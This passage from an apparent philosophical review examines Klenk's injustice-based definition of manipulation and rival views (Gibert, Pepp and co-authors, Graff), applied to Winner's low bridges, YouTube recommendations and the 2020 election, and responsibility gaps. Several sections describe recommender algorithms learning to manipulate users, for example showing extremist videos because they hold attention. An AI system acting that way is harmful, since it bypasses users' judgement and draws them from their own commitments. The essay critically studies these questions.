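Klenk's definition may presuppose the wrong of manipulation rather than explain it. Allen Wood, whom the Stanford entry quotes, warns against "moralized" definitions, which build wrongness into a word's meaning. If murder is by definition wrongful killing, calling a killing murder doesn't explain why it was wrong. Klenk's definition is more informative than "wrongful influence" because it directs us to look for a particular violated right, but the violation of that right then explains the wrong. If Othello complains that Iago deceived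 him, for example, he adds little by saying that he was therefore manipulated.

The wrong also occurs before the manipulation has any effect. If a car seller owes a buyer some concern for her reasons, he wrongs her by making his pitch without that concern, even when she sees through it. Klenk's account implies that manipulated people have been wronged, but it does not explain why those who succumb have a further complaint. Susser and colleagues can point to the pitch's effect on the buyer's decision.

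Sophie Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) addresses what makes manipulation wrong. According to her abstract, printed in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), most philosophers take this wrong to be "basic", meaning that one can define it without reference to any other wrong. They usually define it as an interference with the target's practical reasoning. Gibert rejects the claim that it is basic and defends a Reductive View, on which manipulation is wrong when and because it infringes the target's other rights against interference.

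Gibert's view sounds very like Klenk's, but she is explaining when manipulation is wrong, while he is explaining what it is to be manipulated. Her examples, which Parmer describes in detail in an unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), show the difference. In one, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he makes reckless plays. Gibert thinks the player manipulates him without wronging him at all. Klenk would have to find a violated entitlement or deny, as he does with the chess player, that the opponent was manipulated.

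Parmer objects that Gibert cannot make sense of the ordinary complaint "you manipulated me", since on her view manipulation as such never makes an act wrong. Klenk does better here, because on his account the complaint always implies that someone has violated a right. But another of Parmer's objections applies to both of them, because neither has a general theory of which rights against interference people have. In one example, Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping that Tom, who is not tall, will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested in him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled, which Parmer calls ad hoc because Gibert has no such general theory to support it.

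Klenk most needs an account of the entitlement to be shown reasons, because many of his cases depend on it. People plainly do not owe reasons to everyone they influence. Klenk suggests that the entitlement might rest on a Kantian duty of respect, but a chess player who sets a trap also uses an opponent's reasoning as a tool, and Klenk does not think that this wrongs anyone. Patricia Greenspan's view, which the Stanford entry also reports, fits better. She holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship. Doctors, for example, owe their patients reasons that chess players do not owe each other. What sellers owe their customers is much less settled, so on this view it is also less settled how much advertising is manipulative.

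The entitlement might also rest on autonomy, since people need to see their reasons in order to govern their own lives. That would not commit Klenk to the view he rejects. Gibert says in the abstract that rights against interference may be based on the capacity for autonomous action without being rights against losing it. For example, someone who secretly reads another person's letters and reseals them violates a right that matters partly for the sake of autonomy, even if the owner's choices don't change. On this view, Klenk could agree with Susser and colleagues about why manipulation matters and disagree only about whether every victim loses some autonomy.

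## How technology without intentions can manipulate, and who is responsible

Othello had Iago, and most of the clear victims of manipulation so far have had a manipulator too. To show that technology can manipulate people without intending anything, Klenk needs cases where nobody plays that part. His argument has three steps:

1. An injustice can explain what people think or do even if nobody is committing it now.
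2. A technology can be the source of such an injustice, because of what it makes its users likelier to think or do.
3. If that injustice explains someone's behaviour in the relevant sense, that person has been manipulated, whatever the technology does or does not intend.

The third step follows from Klenk's definition of manipulated behaviour, so his examples have to support the first two.

### Injustice without a present wrongdoer

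For the first step, Klenk uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners believe a speaker less than they should because of prejudice against her social group. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a group cannot make sense of its own experience because the shared language has no words for it. In the 1970s, for example, women lacked an adequate way to talk about sexual harassment, partly because they had little social power. People may have helped to create that gap, but Klenk thinks we can now explain its effects without mentioning them.

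This supports the first step well. A woman who blamed her distress at work on oversensitivity may have done so because of the gap, even if nobody around her was trying to keep her ignorant. But her case also raises a doubt about the third step. Klenk's definition seems to imply that she was manipulated into thinking herself oversensitive, whereas most people would say that society had wronged her in some other way.

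Fricker's example shows that an injustice can occur without anyone scheming to cause it, but leaves open whether one can occur when nobody has failed in a duty to the victims. Klenk treats injustices as violated entitlements, and an entitlement is normally a claim on somebody. If a landslide blocks the only road to a village, the villagers are unlucky, but nobody has violated their rights until the council neglects to clear it. Whether an injustice requires such a failure matters later for the question of responsibility.

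### Affordances and the low bridges

The second step relies on affordances, a term from ecological psychology for the things that an object makes easier or more likely for a given user in a given setting. Klenk (2025) explains in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that an affordance depends on both the object and the user. People sit on chairs because of the chairs' shape, but also because of human bodies and customs. The chapter applies this to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. A gun within reach during a heated argument makes a death more likely, and we can say so without attributing any aims to the gun.

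Technology is not morally neutral, but affording a harm does not in itself violate anyone's rights. A gun in a locked cabinet affords killing and violates nobody's rights. Klenk moves between saying that technology contributes to injustices and saying that its affordances can constitute them. The weaker claim is easy to accept but establishes little. A telephone contributes to every telephone fraud, yet the fraudster manipulates the victim. For technology itself to manipulate people, what it affords must itself violate an entitlement.

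Klenk's clearest attempt at a case of technology manipulating without intentions comes from Langdon Winner's 1980 story of bridges deliberately built too low for buses, which kept some groups from reaching places of recreation. Later scholars have disputed both the motive and the effect. Klenk's argument does not depend on the motive. He argues that all citizens are entitled to use the public beach, that a bridge which keeps some of them away violates this entitlement, and that the city's architecture therefore manipulates them.

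Yet a family whose bus cannot pass under the bridge still wants to go swimming and may know exactly what is stopping them. This looks like obstruction rather than manipulation because the bridge, like the robber in the earlier example, changes what people can do without changing what they want. Klenk's definition also covers actions, so it counts the family's staying home as manipulated behaviour, which is a reason to doubt the definition. The example would be a more convincing case of manipulation if, after some years, the children no longer wanted to go or thought that the beach was not for people like them. Their preference would then be adaptive, like that of the fox with the grapes, and an injustice would have shaped how they think.

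### The recommender system and the stolen election

Recommender systems suit Klenk's purpose better, because what people watch can change what they believe. He argues that if we are entitled to truth, recommender systems help violate that entitlement by making us more likely to believe falsehoods. Their influence may explain why some people believe that the 2020 US election was stolen, and if it does, those people were manipulated on his account.

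To apply this to an actual YouTube viewer, one would have to establish four things:

- **An entitlement:** YouTube owed the viewer something, such as accurate information about the election.
- **A violation:** its recommendations denied the viewer what it owed.
- **An effect on belief:** the recommendations led the viewer to believe that the election was stolen.
- **The right explanatory link:** the viewer believes this because of the violation, and would not have believed it in similar circumstances without one.

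A general entitlement to truth is too broad, since a friend who passed on a wrong date in good faith would violate it. The citizen's entitlement to factual reporting, another of Klenk's examples, is narrower. Citizens can plausibly claim it from a newspaper, but it is less clear that they can claim it from a company that selects videos other people have made.

Making a false belief more likely is not always a violation either. A public library does this when it lends out an inaccurate history book. And if a viewer has subscribed to several channels that allege election fraud, YouTube gives him what he asked for when it recommends more of the same. The case for calling it a violation is stronger when someone wanted news of the vote count and got a series of fabricated stories about ballots.

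Klenk writes that recommender systems "have been shown" to lead to increasingly extreme viewing on YouTube. He cites no study there, and researchers dispute whether this happens to typical viewers. Even if it does, watching the videos may not have caused people to believe in fraud, since those who already suspected it had more reason to click. To find out, researchers would have to give similar viewers different recommendations and compare their beliefs before and after. A Facebook experiment that Klenk mentions elsewhere in the chapter did find an effect of this general kind, but on users' emotions. He acknowledges in his conclusion that much more empirical work is needed.

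The explanatory link is hard to establish because the story that the election was stolen had other prominent sources. Fischer's chapter in the same volume, *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media*, starts with Donald Trump's accusations on Twitter and treats them as the manipulation. If a viewer would have believed Trump anyway, the case fails Klenk's counterfactual test, however many videos YouTube recommended.

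Klenk's argument does work for viewers who had no firm opinion, paid no attention to Trump, looked for news of the vote count, and came to believe the fraud claims because of what YouTube played next, but only if YouTube owed them accuracy. Such viewers may well exist, but the chapter gives no evidence of how many there are.

### Whose intentions?

Several philosophers would object that machines cannot manipulate anyone, because manipulation requires intentions and machines have none. Klenk calls this a *condicio sine qua non* argument, because it relies on a necessary condition for manipulation that technology fails to meet. He replies that the condition applies to manipulating, not to being manipulated. A machine may be incapable of manipulative behaviour and still be the source of an injustice that results in manipulated behaviour.

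To support the claim that technology without intentions can manipulate, Klenk imagines that Iago turns out to be a cyborg like Ava. Whatever was wrong with Othello's belief still seems to be wrong with it. That is true, but the cyborg plants evidence and wins Othello's trust just as the human Iago did, so it is hard to imagine it without a plan. The chapter's clearest case of a false belief with no plan behind it is Othello's bad dream, and Klenk agrees that nobody was manipulated in that case. He can explain the difference by saying that a dream violates no entitlement, but then the cyborg example convinces only those who already accept that injustice is what makes an influence manipulative.

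The premise that machines have no intentions is contested. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, note that no definition of intention is universally accepted and propose definitions for artificial agents. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can treat some conduct of AI systems as intentional for specific purposes without treating the systems as persons or releasing humans from responsibility. They apply this to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. Klenk's argument has the advantage of not depending on how this dispute is resolved.

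Critics of online platforms might instead look for the intention among the people who run them. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, finds this unpromising. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and a company controls its public statements too carefully for them to be good evidence. Individual employees may not have intended the result, or even been able to foresee it, although the company as a whole could. The remaining candidate is the algorithm, but Graff thinks it unwise to base a criticism of platforms on the controversial claim that algorithms have intentions.

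### What the influence is there to do

If intentions are unnecessary, something else has to separate manipulation from other influences that mislead people. Injustice alone does not seem to be enough. Imagine that a railway company carelessly prints the wrong departure time in a timetable. A passenger who has bought a ticket is entitled to the right time, the company violates that entitlement, and the passenger believes that the train leaves at nine because of it. All four of the conditions for the YouTube viewer are met, but nobody would say that the passenger had been manipulated. (The example is not Klenk's, and he does not discuss one like it.)

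Unlike a scheme such as Iago's, the wrong time in the timetable is not there because of its effect on passengers. *Manipulative machines*, another chapter of the volume (Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson 2022), makes manipulation depend on this kind of difference. As Graff quotes the condition, a feature or behaviour that influences someone counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. The condition applies to people, institutions and machines, and does not mention intentions.

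*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the same authors, illustrates the idea with two examples. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, with whom he used to drink, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's face affects him in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, but that effect is not why the stranger looks that way. The post contrasts this with an imaginary Instagram algorithm whose engineer wants only to show people what interests them. The algorithm learns to show extremist videos alongside advertisements for guns, because even viewers who are repelled keep watching. Nobody planned this, yet the videos appear partly because they hold people's attention in a way that bypasses their judgement. The post concludes that the algorithm itself is the manipulator.

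Klenk would also say that the stranger does not manipulate Daniel, but his reason would be that looking like someone violates nobody's rights. The two views differ about the timetable, where only the condition about explanation gives the right answer. They also differ about Winner's bridges. For Klenk, it is enough that the bridges keep people from a beach they are entitled to use. Pepp and her co-authors' verdict would depend on why the bridges were built low, which is disputed.

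In the election example, YouTube's system selects videos because they keep people watching, not because they convince people that the Democrats cheated. If so, their condition implies that the system may manipulate a viewer into watching for another hour, while his belief about the election is a side effect. The belief would meet the condition if convinced viewers watched more and the system had learnt to exploit that. Whether it has learnt this is again an empirical question, and Graff objects that usually nobody can explain a particular output of a neural network. His objection is a problem for claims about individual recommendations, but less so for the general claim that such systems select what holds attention, since Graff himself describes companies training them to do that.

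### Klenk's later work

By 2024 Klenk had come close to this condition, since his revised theory of the manipulator allows a function to take the place of an intention. He argues in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) that a social or technical function can make an influence non-accidental even if nobody intended it. A later post refers to Pepp and her co-authors for "a related perspective" and gives the example of a subscription that is hard to cancel, a design whose function is to keep customers.

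This revised account of the manipulator also affects the chapter's argument. If a recommender system can be manipulative because of its function, its users do have a manipulator, and Klenk can criticise YouTube without claiming that people can be manipulated when there is no manipulator. He would still need that claim for a bridge that blocks buses by accident, or for a gap in the language, but those are the cases in which "manipulated" sounds least natural.

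Klenk's more recent work neither defends nor withdraws the definition in terms of injustice. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, an encyclopedia entry, he keeps the idea that affordances matter morally without any intentions behind them. He concentrates on one affordance, generative AI's invitation to experience its output as if a person had produced it. He cites the 2022 chapter only for the point that influence with a good aim may still use manipulative means. He also asks how we should evaluate cases in which a system misleads someone and no human intention accounts for this, but he does not look for a violated entitlement to answer the question.

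Two research projects may supply what the definition lacks. LMU Munich's *A Relational Ethics of Manipulation* describes one that ran until November 2025 and studied how manipulation works between parents, friends and lovers, and whether relationships with AI can create ethical obligations. If they can, that would help establish what a system's users are entitled to. The other project, CareNow, runs from 2026 to 2031. According to UTN's *ERC Starting Grant ‚CareNow!‘*, it develops a new theory of manipulation around the concept of "deliberative care". CORDIS's *Rethinking manipulation in a social world*, the European Union's description of the project, adds that the theory will cover neglect of the conditions for sound reasoning as well as malicious interference. The women Fricker describes, who lacked the words for what was happening to them, would be a natural example of such neglect. The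 new theory may therefore keep the idea behind the 2022 account but replace injustice with a failure of care.

### Who is responsible?

If people can be manipulated without a manipulator, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for the wrong. Klenk recognises this problem, called a responsibility gap, and gives two answers.

Klenk first points out that we can still ask whether the people who invented or deployed the technology are responsible, just as superiors would have to answer for what their soldiers do even if the soldiers themselves could not be held responsible. This is correct, but there may still be no one who is responsible, because the developers may have taken every reasonable precaution and could not have known that the technology would manipulate people.

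His other answer is that the ethics of technology should concentrate on forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent manipulated behaviour in future. The abstract of *Prometheus' Legacy*, a 2020 chapter listed among his publications on PhilPeople, objects more broadly that discussions of technology are mostly about assigning and avoiding culpability, and compares this to the Olympian gods' vengeful reaction when Prometheus played with fire.

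But a duty to prevent something has to belong to someone in particular, and Klenk calls it only "our" responsibility in the conclusion. Nor can this duty replace blame for long, because a company that learns its system misleads people and leaves it running has failed in its forward-looking duty, and we can blame it for that. The responsibility gap therefore covers, at most, the period before anyone could have known that the system was misleading people.

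Klenk's definition narrows the gap in another way. If a violated entitlement is a claim on somebody, then whenever a person has been manipulated, someone owed them something and did not provide it. That party may have a good excuse, but can always be asked to explain why they did not provide it.

Graff starts from the company's conduct instead. He holds that online influence is pro tanto wrongful if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. This is a form of negligence, like that of a housing company whose building collapses on its tenants. It differs from the negligence in Klenk's theory of the manipulator, which is negligence about reasons. Graff leaves open whether the influence should be called manipulation.

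In Klenk's main example, Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. While scrolling through photographs of friends at parties on a fictional platform, she begins to feel dissatisfied with her life. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The algorithm has learnt that people like her respond to this sequence in the evening. One concert hardly matters, but if this keeps happening, her life will reflect her own commitments less and less. The company cannot know about her plan to learn French, but it can predict that a system which detects moods precisely, and exploits them whenever doing so is profitable, will draw many users away from their commitments.

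Graff does not have to prove that Alice in particular lost any autonomy. Someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even if they never develop cancer. This makes his view much easier to apply to the election than Klenk's. A critic of YouTube would have to show that its system predictably exposed viewers to falsehoods they could easily mistake for good reasons, but would not have to trace any one viewer's belief to a recommendation.

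| View | Who has to answer | For what | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klenk, 2022 | Inventors and deployers; "our" duty in future | Injustices that shape what people think or do | A violated entitlement that explains someone's behaviour |
| Pepp and co-authors | Companies that release algorithms | Too little precaution with a potential manipulator | An influence that bypasses reason and occurs partly because it does |
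| Graff | Companies that deploy algorithms | Avoidable risks to users' autonomy | A predictable risk, with or without a known victim |

All three call for companies to act before harm is done. *The Ethics of Generative AI* also counts users among those responsible. Klenk writes there that generative AI "redistributes and sometimes obscures" responsibility, because people come to defer to a system that seems to exercise judgement, which makes it unclear how much responsibility lies with them and how much with its developers or deployers.

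Graff's view also has a drawback, because it requires social media to be riskier for autonomy than ordinary life, in which moods and chance encounters also lead people away from their plans. He thinks it is riskier because algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday dealings do not. He cites a leaked Facebook document from 2017 according to which the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless", though Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. But he presents his examples as illustrations rather than comprehensive evidence, and describes the research on social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive.
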